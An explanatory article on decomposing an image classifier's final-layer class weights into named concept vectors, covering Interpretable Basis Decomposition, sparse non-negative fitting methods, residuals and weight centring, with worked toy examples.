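# Reading an image classifier's output weights as combinations of concepts

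## What does the last layer of an image classifier compute?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "bus", "goldfish" or "living room". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which consist of many layers. Each layer turns one set of numbers into another, using weights adjusted during training on example pictures. The last layer, or head, is far simpler than the rest of the network. It has one list of weights for each class, called the class weight vector. To score a class, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding number that the earlier layers computed from the picture, then adds up the results.

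Weight decomposition interprets the last layer by writing a class's weight vector as a sum of a few vectors, each standing for something a person can recognise, plus a remainder. For example, the weight vector for "bus" becomes an amount of wheels, an amount of windows and a remainder. The method doesn't explain how the earlier layers get from pixels to anything like "wheels".

### From the picture to the feature vector

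One example of an image classifier is ResNet-50, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a dataset with 1.28 million training images. The input is a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before. Through the network, the grid shrinks and the number of values in each cell grows, until a 7 × 7 grid remains with 2,048 values in every cell. These values form 2,048 maps of 49 cells, one from each unit of the last convolutional layer (other writers call a unit a "neuron" or "channel"). A unit's map has high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that activates the unit.

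The network then averages each map over its 49 cells. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this step, called global average pooling. The network in that paper had one map per class and used the averages directly as class scores, so it had no class weights to read. ResNet-50 has about twice as many maps as classes and puts a linear layer after the pooling. Averaging discards position, so a wheel on the left counts for roughly as much as a wheel on the right. The 2,048 averages form the feature vector $a$, and the picture affects the network's answer only through $a$. No entry of $a$ is negative, because ResNet's last operation before the pooling sets negative values to zero.

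Vision transformers compute the feature vector differently. The model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the class token. Each layer mixes information across the vectors, and the final class token alone serves as $a$. It has 768, 1,024 or 1,280 entries, depending on model size. To adapt the network to a new set of classes, the team replaced the old head with a single linear layer.

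That design is still current. *DINOv3* (2025) trained an image encoder without class labels, then tested it on ImageNet by freezing it and training one linear layer on its class token. *DINOv3* released such a head only for its largest model, and *CanViT* (2026) later trained heads for five smaller ones. The encoder and the head can therefore come from different people, and an interpretation of class weights applies only to the head that contains them. Some heads have more than one layer. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compressed the encoder's 4,096 features to 512 numbers before the final linear step. In a classifier like that, the class weights apply to the 512 numbers, so "feature vector" refers to those numbers.

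### From the feature vector to probabilities

For class $k$, the head multiplies every feature by the matching weight, sums the products, and adds a constant:

$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the class weight vector and $b_k$ the constant. The result is the class score, or logit. In ResNet-50, the head has 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 constants. The features it receives are never negative, so a positive weight can only raise a score and a negative weight can only lower it. In the vision transformer, the final normalisation step produces features of both signs, so a negative weight on a negative feature raises the score.

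Scores can be any size and need not add up to anything. Softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\text{score}_k}}{\sum_j e^{\text{score}_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives "bus" a score of 5, "tram" 3 and "goldfish" 1. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

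A breakdown of $w_{\text{bus}}$ explains the bus score, but not why "bus" scored higher than "tram", which depends on the difference $w_{\text{bus}} - w_{\text{tram}}$ and on the two constants. For example, wheels may add a large but equal amount to both scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Adding the same vector to every class weight vector would even change the breakdown of each class without changing any of the probabilities.

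### Why the raw weights are unreadable

In ResNet-50's last layer, the row of weights for "bus" has 2,048 positive and negative numbers, one per input unit. Sorting them by size gives a list of the units that count most for buses, but the list is useful only if one knows what each unit stands for.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling of single units. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them pixel by pixel. They ran the images through a network and, for each unit, set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. They then enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and compared the area above the threshold with the area people had marked for each of 1,197 concepts. They scored each match by intersection over union,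 which is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If a unit's best concept scored above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector and labelled it with that concept.

That threshold is low, and even good detectors exceed it by less than one might expect. In a 152-layer ResNet trained to recognise scenes, the best "train" unit scored 0.293 and the best "dog" unit 0.216. Still, human raters accepted many of the automatic labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written.

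A harder problem is that a unit may need more than one label. Bau and colleagues show a unit that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) examined the units just before the head of ResNet-50, whose activations the class weights multiply. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activate it most, cropped them to the part responsible, and sorted the crops into two groups with CLIP, a separate network that places similar-looking images close together. For a few hundred of the 2,048 units, the two groups showed clearly different things. One unit responds to printed letters and to orcas, and another to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Most units looked fairly pure, including those for "chain" and "seashore".

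*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher share of mixed units. Most of the units analysed in a late layer of Inception V3, another ImageNet network, were mixed to some degree. The two counts are hard to compare because the networks differ and "to some degree" is a weaker condition than a clear split. Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on how similarity is judged. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, although the classifier may well treat them as one pattern.

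Whatever the true share of ambiguous units, a few hundred are enough to make the row of weights for "bus" hard to interpret. A large weight on the unit that responds to both letters and orcas presumably reflects lettering on the side of the vehicle, but we can't tell from the weight alone. *VisionLogic* (2025) also reports single concepts that several units detect together, so the weight a class puts on one visible thing may be spread across several entries in the row.

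### A concept as a direction

A concept can be a combination of units instead of a single unit. The vector $a$ is an arrow in a space with 2,048 axes, one for each unit. Each unit corresponds to the direction along its own axis. Every other direction mixes units in fixed proportions, and some of those mixtures may match something recognisable better than any single unit does. A concept vector $q$ is such a direction, usually represented by an arrow of length 1. The product $q \cdot a$ measures how far the picture's features extend in that direction.

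The review *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the common method for finding these directions. To find one for wheels, one collects pictures with and without wheels, computes the features of both sets, fits a flat boundary between them, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. O'Mahony and colleagues instead started from mixed units, such as one that responded to both apples and sports pitches. They grouped the images that activated this unit most by the similarity of their full feature vectors, then averaged the vectors in each group, which gave one direction for apples and another for pitches. In a small test of such directions, eight people were asked to pick out the one image that belonged to a different concept, and they were right every time.

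The choice of directions matters, however. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes to replace the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. A network could undo the rotation and classify exactly as well, but the number of different concepts for which they could find a detector fell by 80%. The units therefore match concepts much better than random directions do. Directions found by searching can match concepts better than the units, so a method that interprets weights as combinations of concepts depends heavily on that search.

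Superposition may be one reason why units mix features. It is the idea that networks represent more features than they have units, so features have to share units. If this is true, there may well be more useful concept directions than axes.

### Splitting the score

A dictionary is the set of concept vectors from which a reading may draw. Given one, a class weight vector can take the form

$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

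The coefficient $s_i$ is the amount of concept $i$ in the class's weight vector. The decomposition is sparse if only a few coefficients differ from zero. The residual $r$ is the part of the weight vector that the chosen concepts don't account for. With the residual included, the equation is exact. Taking the dot product of both sides with $a$ splits the class score into one contribution per concept, $s_i \, (q_i \cdot a)$, a contribution $r \cdot a$ from the residual, and the unchanged constant $b_k$.

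A toy network with only three features shows the arithmetic. Let the wheel direction be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the window direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the weights for "bus" be (1.52, 1.96, 0.98), which equals 2 × wheel + 1 × window + a residual of (0.32, −0.24, 0.18). Two pictures with features (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) then give:

| Part of the bus weights | First picture | Second picture |
|---|---|---|
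| Wheel, coefficient 2 | 5.20 | 4.40 |
| Window, coefficient 1 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| Residual | 1.08 | 0.02 |
| Score before the constant | 8.48 | 6.42 |

The coefficients and the residual vector are the same in both columns because they belong to the class, but their contributions to the score depend on the picture. The residual supplies about an eighth of the first score and almost none of the second, so a residual's length is only a rough guide to how much of a given prediction is unexplained.

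The score for class $k$ is computed from the dot product of the weight vector $w_k$ and the feature vector $a$, and either vector can be decomposed. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues) decomposes the weights, which is done once per class and holds for every image. One can instead leave $w_k$ whole and write $a$ as a sum of dictionary vectors. This has to be repeated for each image, but the same decomposition serves all classes. Many researchers now do it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that reconstruct feature vectors from a few active units of a large learned dictionary.

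### Drawing a contribution on the picture

Global average pooling has a useful side effect. Write $A(x,y)$ for the 2,048 values in one cell of ResNet-50's final grid. The feature vector is the average of these over the 49 cells, and multiplying by fixed weights before averaging gives the same result as multiplying afterwards:

$$w_k \cdot a = \frac{1}{49} \sum_{x,y} w_k \cdot A(x,y)$$

Each cell therefore contributes its own share of the score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, stretched this grid of shares to the size of the photograph and called the resulting heatmap a class activation map. They set the constant to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy. If a network keeps its constants, the map leaves out $b_k$. In their photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and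 the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below.

Any vector can replace $w_k$ in this equation. Using $s_i q_i$ gives a heatmap of where the wheels raised the bus score. The heatmaps of all the concepts and the residual add up to the class activation map. The weight decomposition describes a class in general, and these heatmaps show how it applies to a single prediction.

The map is exact as arithmetic on the final grid, but its position on the photograph is less certain. In ResNet-50, each grid cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but its values depend on a much wider area. Zhou and colleagues tested the positions by drawing boxes around the bright regions and comparing them with the true positions of objects. Their best network, trained without boxes, missed on 37.1% of the test images when allowed five predictions, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, which was trained with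 boxes. For these tests, they had to rebuild older networks that had several layers between the grid and the scores, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

The equation also holds only if $a$ is an average over positions, and a class token is not one. In the experiments in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), even classifiers trained specifically on single patch vectors did very poorly when the vision transformer had been trained with a class token, so applying the class weights to each patch vector would probably not work well either. Some transformers, such as Swin, use global average pooling instead (*Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling*, 2025), and for those the sum over positions works as it does for ResNet.

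## How is a class's weight vector broken into named concepts?

Writing "bus" as wheels plus windows plus a remainder requires a vector for each concept and a rule for choosing which concepts to include. Zhou and colleagues introduced both in 2018 in a method called Interpretable Basis Decomposition. They took the concepts from hand-labelled images, and most of their results are for scene-recognition networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place, such as "living room" and "shoe shop".

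### Training a detector for each concept

The concepts came from Broden, the hand-annotated image collection that Bau and colleagues assembled to label single units. Zhou and colleagues wanted to explain high-level features, so they kept only objects and their parts. They also dropped every concept with fewer than ten images. These steps left 660 concepts and about 30,000 images.

For each concept, they trained a detector on top of the finished network. A detector is a linear classifier that takes the values $A(x,y)$ in one cell of the final grid and computes the probability that the concept is present in that cell:

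$$p_c(x,y) = \sigma\big(v_c \cdot A(x,y) + \beta_c\big)$$

Here $v_c$ holds the detector's weights, $\beta_c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. They obtained the correct answers by shrinking the hand-drawn outlines to the size of the grid. One cell often covers several concepts, such as a wheel and a car door, so they trained each detector independently.

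Most concepts are absent from most cells, so a detector that always output "no" would be right nearly everywhere. Training therefore used a fixed ratio of one positive cell to 20 negative ones, with the negatives chosen through five rounds of hard negative mining. In each round, cells that the detector wrongly scored high became training examples for the next. For instance, a wheel detector might be trained on dinner plates and round windows as negatives.

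The trained weights $v_c$ give the concept's direction, but their size depends on accidents of training, so Zhou and colleagues subtracted a mean and scaled the result to length 1:

$$q_c = \frac{v_c - \bar{v}_c}{\lVert v_c - \bar{v}_c \rVert}$$

The paper doesn't define the mean. If it is the average of all the detectors, subtracting it removes whatever the detectors have in common. If it is the average of one detector's own entries, subtracting it removes any tendency to respond to all features at once. The scaling makes the coefficients of different concepts comparable. It doesn't affect how well a concept fits a class, because a larger coefficient can make up for a shorter vector.

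Detectors work better on some networks than on others. Zhou and colleagues measured this by average precision, which equals 1 if every cell with the concept scores higher than every cell without it. The mean across concepts was 0.625 for AlexNet, 0.691 for VGG16 (a deeper network of a similar kind), 0.784 for ResNet-18 and 0.804 for ResNet-50. A "wheel" vector from AlexNet therefore represents wheels less reliably than one from ResNet-50, which matters when interpreting the results below.

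All of this requires someone to label the concepts in advance. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) proposes a method that doesn't need labels, but says that labels may make the explanations more faithful.

### Choosing the concepts for a class

Once the concepts for a class are fixed, finding their coefficients is a least-squares problem: choose $s_1, \dots, s_n$ to make the residual $r = w_k - (s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n)$ as short as possible. Zhou and colleagues added two conditions. Every coefficient must be positive, since "minus a sofa" is harder to understand than "a sofa", and there should be few concepts. Yeh and colleagues write the whole task as one problem, with $m$ as the largest number of concepts allowed:

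$$\min_{s} \; \Big\lVert w_k - \sum_i s_i q_i \Big\rVert \quad \text{with every } s_i \ge 0 \text{ and at most } m \text{ of them non-zero}$$

Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, because 660 concepts form about $10^{16}$ different sets of seven, too many to try. The search tries each concept on its own and keeps the one that leaves the shortest residual. It then tries adding each remaining concept, recomputing all the coefficients each time, and again keeps the best. Finding seven concepts this way takes 4,599 small fits.

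A toy network with three features shows the steps. The dictionary contains wheel = (1, 0, 0), window = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and fur = (0, 0, 1). The weight vector for "bus" is (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), which has length 2.03.

| Concepts tried | Best coefficients | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1.8 | 0.94 |
| Window | 1.72 | 1.08 |
| Fur | 0 | 2.03 |
| Wheel and window | 1.2 and 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Wheel and fur | 1.8 and 0 | 0.94 |

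The first round adds wheel to the sum, and the second adds window with a coefficient of 1.0. The coefficient of wheel then drops from 1.8 to 1.2, because the two vectors point partly the same way and window now covers some of what wheel had covered alone. A coefficient therefore depends on which other concepts are in the sum, and it means little without their coefficients.

The search ends there, since fur could only help with a coefficient of −0.5. The result is

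$$w_{\text{bus}} = 1.2 \, q_{\text{wheel}} + 1.0 \, q_{\text{window}} + (0, 0, -0.5)$$

and the residual has about 25% of the length of the bus vector. In this toy network we know what the residual is: fur counts against a bus. The decomposition doesn't name it, even though "fur" is in the dictionary. The same thing happens in real networks. When no concept can shorten the residual any further, the product of the residual with every concept vector in the dictionary is zero or negative. Evidence against the class therefore ends up in the residual, mixed with everything for which the dictionary has no vector.

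A greedy search can also miss the best combination of concepts. Suppose the class weights are (1, 1, 0) and the dictionary holds wheel = (1, 0, 0), door = (0, 1, 0) and van = (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). Wheel and door would reproduce the weights exactly. But van is the best single match, so the search picks it first, and after the second pick the residual is still 47% as long as the original weight vector. Broad concepts that overlap with several narrow ones make this mistake more likely.

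### From the class to one photograph

The finished sum splits the score of any picture into contributions $s_i \, (q_i \cdot a)$ from the concepts and $r \cdot a$ from the residual, as before. For a picture with features $a$ = (1, 0.5, 2), the toy classifier gives

- wheel: 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2
- window: 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.0
- residual: −0.5 × 2 = −1.0

so the score is 1.2 before the constant. The residual is a quarter of the vector's length, yet it cancels almost half of what the two concepts contribute. Suppose "truck" scores 1.5 on the same picture and both constants are zero. The classifier then answers "truck", while someone who added up only the named parts would get 2.2 for "bus" and expect the opposite answer.

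The products $q_i \cdot a$ are also a matter of degree. The decomposition leaves out the detector's constant $\beta_c$, which sets the threshold between "no wheel" and "wheel", so a picture without wheels will usually still get some contribution from the wheel vector.

Zhou and colleagues present the contributions as percentages. For a photograph that the network classified as "topiary garden", they list hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%), tail (6.6%), brush (5.7%), sculpture (5.2%), sheep (4.5%), flower (3.4%) and a residual of 46.0%. Gardeners often clip topiary into the shapes of animals, which may explain "tail" and "sheep". For a "living room", the largest contributions are wall (24.8%), sofa (9.3%) and table (6.25%), with a residual of 40.2%. Such percentages are easy to read only when every part is positive. In the toy picture, for example, wheels would supply 100% of the score, windows 83%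 and the residual −83%.

Some networks have several layers between the grid and the scores, so they have no single weight vector per class that applies to the grid. To make concept heatmaps for these networks, Zhou and colleagues borrowed from Grad-CAM, which replaces $w_k$ with the gradient of the class score, averaged over the grid. The gradient measures how fast the score changes with each feature. Because it differs from picture to picture, the search must be repeated for every picture and doesn't describe the class as a whole. To compare classes across networks, they instead replaced the last layers of AlexNet and VGG16 with pooling and a single linear layer, and retrained them.

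### What the decompositions contained

The obvious concepts were broadly the same across the four networks, but the rest differed. For "shoe shop", "shoe" was a key component in all four. VGG16's components also included "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet's included "glass" and "check-in-desk". Several classes in one network can share a concept in different amounts. In ResNet-18, for example, a group of scene classes all contained "cliff", with different coefficients.

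Zhou and colleagues also looked for cases where a network was right for the wrong reasons. VGG16 correctly labelled one photograph "crosswalk" and another "market", but "airplane" was among the top contributions to the first answer, and "sofa" contributed to the second. ResNet-18 gave the same answers with more relevant concepts. Both networks misclassified a photograph of a recreation room where people had covered a table with playing cards. ResNet-18 answered "art school", with contributions from "hand", "paper" and "drawing", and VGG16 answered "cafeteria", with contributions from "table", "chair" and "map".

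The playing-card example is where the method seems most useful to me as a reader's tool: -

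## Why use few concepts, and why no negative ones?

Zhou and colleagues allowed only a few concepts, each with a positive coefficient. Each of these constraints usually lengthens the residual and can never shorten it, so they are justified only if they make the result easier to read.

### Why leave out negative concepts?

A reader can picture "wheels", but "minus a tiger" brings nothing particular to mind. A few concepts have natural opposites, such as day and night, but most don't. Zhou and colleagues give this as their reason for excluding negative concepts, and Yeh and colleagues repeat it in their review, but neither group tests it.

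*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) breaks an image's features into words and also rules out negative weights, for the same reason. It reports that allowing them slightly improved the fit but made the words match people's captions less well. This is weak evidence about readability, because captions describe what a picture contains, and the negative weights often went to things that weren't in it. In a user study, participants also preferred SpLiCE's explanations to those of a method that allows negative weights, but the two methods used different vocabularies, so the signs may not explain the preference.

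A better argument, I think, is that signed coefficients let overlapping concepts cancel. Take a dictionary with wheel = (1, 0, 0) and tyre = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a class with weights (0, 1, 0). With free signs, the fit is exact:

$$(0, 1, 0) = 1.67 \, q_{\text{tyre}} - 1.33 \, q_{\text{wheel}}$$

This reads as "tyres but no wheels", which describes no vehicle. The second term serves only to cancel most of the first. With non-negative coefficients, the best fit is 0.6 × tyre, and the residual is 80% as long as the class vector. The long residual correctly indicates that the dictionary has no good concept for this class.

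Non-negative sums are natural in some other fields. *Matrix-wise $\ell_0$-constrained Sparse Nonnegative Least Squares* (Nadisic, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of identifying the materials in one pixel of a hyperspectral image. A pixel can't contain a negative amount of grass. Class weights have no such limit, because a classifier can treat fur as evidence against a bus. For class weights, non-negativity is therefore a choice about presentation, and it can hide evidence that the classifier counts against a class.

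### How many terms can people use?

People can check five claims about a bus against what they know about buses, but they won't check five hundred. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports human studies that found an upper limit of 32 concepts, and contrasts this with the 660 concepts of Zhou and colleagues. But 660 is the size of their whole dictionary, and the breakdown of a single class shows far fewer.

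Other evidence comes from explanations written as logical rules. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes experiments in which participants read a recommendation and an explanation of 2, 5 or 10 lines, then said whether the machine learning system agreed with the recommendation. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) summarises a series of six experiments on rule-based explanations, in which longer explanations led to less accurate answers, slower responses and lower ratings. Length is probably a bigger problem for rules than for lists of concepts, because a reader has to work through rules line by line.

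A shorter explanation isn't always better, though. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, raters on average preferred several concept heatmaps to a single heatmap for the whole class, although some preferred the single one. The interface showed at most four heatmaps, so we can't tell from this study whether people would want more.

Even a readable explanation may not help people predict what a classifier will do. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) tested this with text classifiers. Participants could edit a text and see how the prediction and its explanation changed. They later predicted the classifier's output on new texts only slightly better than chance, and access to explanations made no detectable difference. This was true even of linear models, which compute a score from one weight per word and which many researchers consider inherently readable.

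A short list of concepts also leaves out part of the weights. Suppose a class weight vector consists of 50 perpendicular concepts in equal amounts. Any five of them account for a tenth of its squared length, and the residual is still 95% as long as the original vector. A network trained to have a sparse head avoids this problem because each of its class scores depends on only a few terms.

### Three ways to choose the terms

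The least-squares problem given earlier puts a limit on the number of terms. A common alternative replaces the limit with a penalty on the total of the coefficients. With the concept vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $C$, and the coefficients in a list $s$, the problem becomes

$$\min_{s \ge 0} \; \lVert w_k - C s \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_i s_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ generally leaves fewer terms. Sometimes neither a limit nor a penalty is needed. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, show that the condition $s \ge 0$ alone can work about as well as an explicit penalty if the dictionary has certain additional properties, which a dictionary of visual concepts may lack.

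Nadisic and colleagues describe an exact solver for the version that limits the number of concepts. It arranges the possible sets of concepts in a tree and skips any branch that can't beat the best set found so far. It becomes slow once the dictionary has more than a few tens of vectors, so a dictionary of 660 needs an approximate method.

A toy example shows how three approximate methods differ. The weights for "tractor" are (4, 1, 0.8), and the dictionary contains wheel = (1, 0, 0), tyre = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and door = (0, 0, 1). We want to approximate the weights using two concepts.

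Zhou and colleagues used **greedy selection**. Wheel alone leaves a residual of length 1.28, compared with 1.79 for tyre and 4.12 for door, so the search picks wheel first. Adding tyre then shortens the residual to 0.80, and adding door only to 1.00, so it picks tyre second.

**Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit** skips the trial fits:

1. Multiply the current residual by every concept vector, and add the concept with the largest positive product.
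2. Refit all the coefficients with the condition that none is negative.
3. Compute the new residual, and repeat until the list is full or no product is positive.

For the tractor, the first products are 4 for wheel, 3.8 for tyre and 0.8 for door. Wheel has the largest product, so it enters first, leaving the residual (0, 1, 0.8). The products with this residual are 0.6 for tyre and 0.8 for door, so door enters next.

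**The non-negative lasso** solves the version with the penalty. It can start with $\lambda$ so large that every coefficient is zero, and then lower it. At each value of $\lambda$, every concept in the sum has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual, and no other concept has a larger one. Wheel enters when $\lambda$ falls below 4, tyre below 3 and door below 0.8, so at $\lambda = 1$ the sum contains wheel and tyre.

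| Method | Concepts and coefficients | Length of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | wheel 2.67, tyre 1.67 | 0.80 |
| Matching pursuit | wheel 4.00, door 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lasso with λ = 1 | wheel 2.11, tyre 1.11 | 1.32 |

Greedy selection gives the closest fit, but a reader probably learns more from "wheel and door" than from "wheel and tyre". The lasso chose the same concepts as greedy selection but shrank both coefficients, because the penalty grows with their size, so its residual is even longer than the residual from wheel alone. Refitting the chosen concepts without the penalty fixes this. Nadisic and colleagues list this bias among the lasso's drawbacks, along with the lack of any direct relation between $\lambda$ and the number of terms. Computing the solutions for all values of $\lambda$ avoids the second problem.

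When matching pursuit adds a concept and refits the coefficients, an earlier coefficient can fall below zero. Yaghoobi, Wu and Davies (2015) illustrate this in *Fast Non-Negative Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* with two vectors 30 degrees apart. To move one unit perpendicular to the first vector, toward the second, the fit has to subtract 1.73 from the first vector's coefficient. If that coefficient was smaller than 1.73, it would turn negative, so the non-negative refit holds it at zero.

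Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues (2017), in *An optimized version of non-negative OMP*, found that removing concepts whose coefficients are zero helps. They simulated signals with a known set of components and a dictionary in which some vectors nearly coincided. With 15 true components and no noise, the usual method found 35% of them, and the version that drops zero coefficients found 96%. With 30 components, the figures were 30% and 52%. Dropping a concept would also help in the earlier example, where the greedy search picked "van" before "wheel" and "door". After the third pick, the fit is exact and the coefficient of "van" is zero, so "van" can be removed.

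Overlap between concepts causes most of these differences. Suppose a vector is exactly a non-negative sum of $K$ dictionary vectors. *Exact recovery analysis of non-negative orthogonal greedy algorithms* proves that ordinary matching pursuit finds those $K$ vectors, with non-negative weights, if the dot product of every two dictionary vectors is below $1/(2K-1)$ in absolute value. For seven concepts, that limit is 0.077. Wheel and tyre in the toy dictionary have a dot product of 0.8, and directions for real objects that usually appear together may well exceed the limit too.

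Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011), in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*, compared the two selection rules without the sign condition. They found neither uniformly better, though trial fits had some advantage when dictionary vectors overlapped. Matching pursuit needs far less computation. To choose seven concepts from 660, it does seven refits, while a plain greedy search does 4,599. This difference hardly matters for the last layer of one classifier, because the search runs only once per class.

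### What lies outside the cone

The sums of a set of vectors with non-negative coefficients form a cone. For two vectors, the cone is the wedge between them. If wheel = (1, 0, 0) and window = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the wedge is 53 degrees wide. Allowing negative coefficients would expand it to the whole plane. In *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Subspaces (SLiCS)*, Li, Phan and colleagues (2025) give each concept its own cone with several vectors as its edges, which allows for variation within a concept such as "animal".

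With no limit on the number of terms, least squares finds the point in the cone closest to $w_k$, and the residual is the vector from that point to $w_k$. In the toy bus classifier with weights (1.8, 0.8, −0.5), the closest point is (1.8, 0.8, 0). The bus vector lies about 14 degrees outside the cone, and the sine of that angle, 0.25, is the ratio of the residual's length to the bus vector's length.

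Even a big dictionary covers little of a large feature space. If 660 concept vectors were perpendicular in the 2,048 dimensions of ResNet-50, they would account on average for 32% of the squared length of a random vector, using coefficients of either sign. Requiring non-negative coefficients would halve this to 16%, because about half of the coefficients would otherwise be negative. The residual would then be about 92% as long as the vector, compared with 82% when either sign is allowed.

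Real class vectors aren't random, and their concepts fit them better than this. Zhou and colleagues still report a mean residual of 65.9% for ResNet-50 on scenes, which they present as a measure of what their dictionary lacks. Allowing only a few concepts and no negative ones must also add to the residual, but the paper doesn't report a fit without these restrictions.

### A positive coefficient can lower the score

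A concept contributes $s_i \, (q_i \cdot a)$ to the score, and $q_i \cdot a$ can be negative. Suppose the wheel vector is (0.8, −0.6, 0), its coefficient for "bus" is 1.2, and a picture has the features (1, 2, 0). The dot product is −0.4, so "wheel" lowers the bus score by 0.48. ResNet-50's features are never negative, but concept vectors usually have negative entries, because a detector learns what distinguishes wheels from other things.

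Non-negative coefficients keep minus signs out of the description of the class, but the explanation of a picture can still contain them. Someone who sees "wheel: −0.48" has to interpret it as something like "this picture looks unlike the wheels in the training examples", which is the kind of statement that requiring non-negative coefficients was supposed to avoid.

Concept vectors with no negative entries would solve this for ResNet-50, since every contribution would be zero or positive. But ResNet-50's class vectors contain many negative weights, and adding non-negative multiples of these concept vectors can't produce a negative weight, so all the negative weights would be left in the residual.

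### Comparisons bring the minus signs back

The classifier's answer depends on differences between class scores. Suppose the concept parts of two classes are

$$w_{\text{bus}} = 1.2 \, q_{\text{wheel}} + 1.0 \, q_{\text{window}}, \qquad w_{\text{tram}} = 0.5 \, q_{\text{wheel}} + 1.4 \, q_{\text{window}}$$

Then their difference is

$$w_{\text{bus}} - w_{\text{tram}} = 0.7 \, q_{\text{wheel}} - 0.4 \, q_{\text{window}}$$

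Swapping the two classes flips both signs, so one minus sign remains. Here, the minus sign on windows simply means that they count more for a tram than for a bus. The objection that "minus a window" doesn't describe anything applies to a description of a single class, and is much weaker when there is a second class to compare it with.

### The residual depends on an arbitrary choice

Adding the same vector to every class weight vector leaves all the probabilities as they were, but it can change the decomposition completely.

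The toy bus vector has a residual of (0, 0, −0.5), which means that fur counts against a bus. Adding (0, 0, 0.5) to every class's vector changes the bus vector to (1.8, 0.8, 0), which equals 1.2 × wheel + 1.0 × window exactly, so the residual is gone. A class whose weight for fur was zero now contains 0.5 × fur. The new classifier gives the same probabilities as the original for every picture, even though only the original has unexplained evidence in its bus vector.

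Percentages are even easier to change. If we add 100 × wheel to every class, the bus vector becomes (101.8, 0.8, −0.5). The residual's length stays the same, but it is now only 0.5% of the vector's length. By this measure, wheels explain nearly everything about every class, including goldfish. A small relative residual therefore means little unless we know what shared offset the class weights include.

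The usual way of training narrows the choice. For each training picture, plain gradient descent changes $w_k$ in proportion to $(y_k - p_k)\,a$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The $y_k$ and the probabilities $p_k$ each add up to 1, so the changes to all the class vectors sum to zero. The average class vector therefore keeps its random starting value. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and pulls this average towards zero. Optimisers that rescale the change to each weight separately break the exact cancellation.

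### What centring the weights costs

An obvious remedy is to subtract the average class vector from every class before decomposing:

$$w_k' = w_k - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes. Adding the same vector to every class's weights also adds it to their average, so subtracting the average removes it. Two heads that differ only by such a shift therefore have the same centred weights and the same decomposition.

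However, centring the coefficients makes the decomposition of "bus" depend on the other classes. Suppose the coefficients of "wheel" are 1.2 for bus, 0.9 for tram and 0 for goldfish. Subtracting their average, 0.7, gives 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. If the goldfish class is replaced by a lorry class with a coefficient of 1.5, the average rises to 1.2 and the centred coefficient for bus falls to zero, although the bus class's own weights have not changed.

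Centring also conflicts with the rule against negative coefficients. The centred vectors add up to zero, so a concept that counts for some classes has to count against others, unless the dictionary contains opposite concepts that can replace the negative coefficients. In the goldfish example, the −0.7 × wheel term has to go into the residual. The same problem arises without explicit centring if training has left the head nearly centred.

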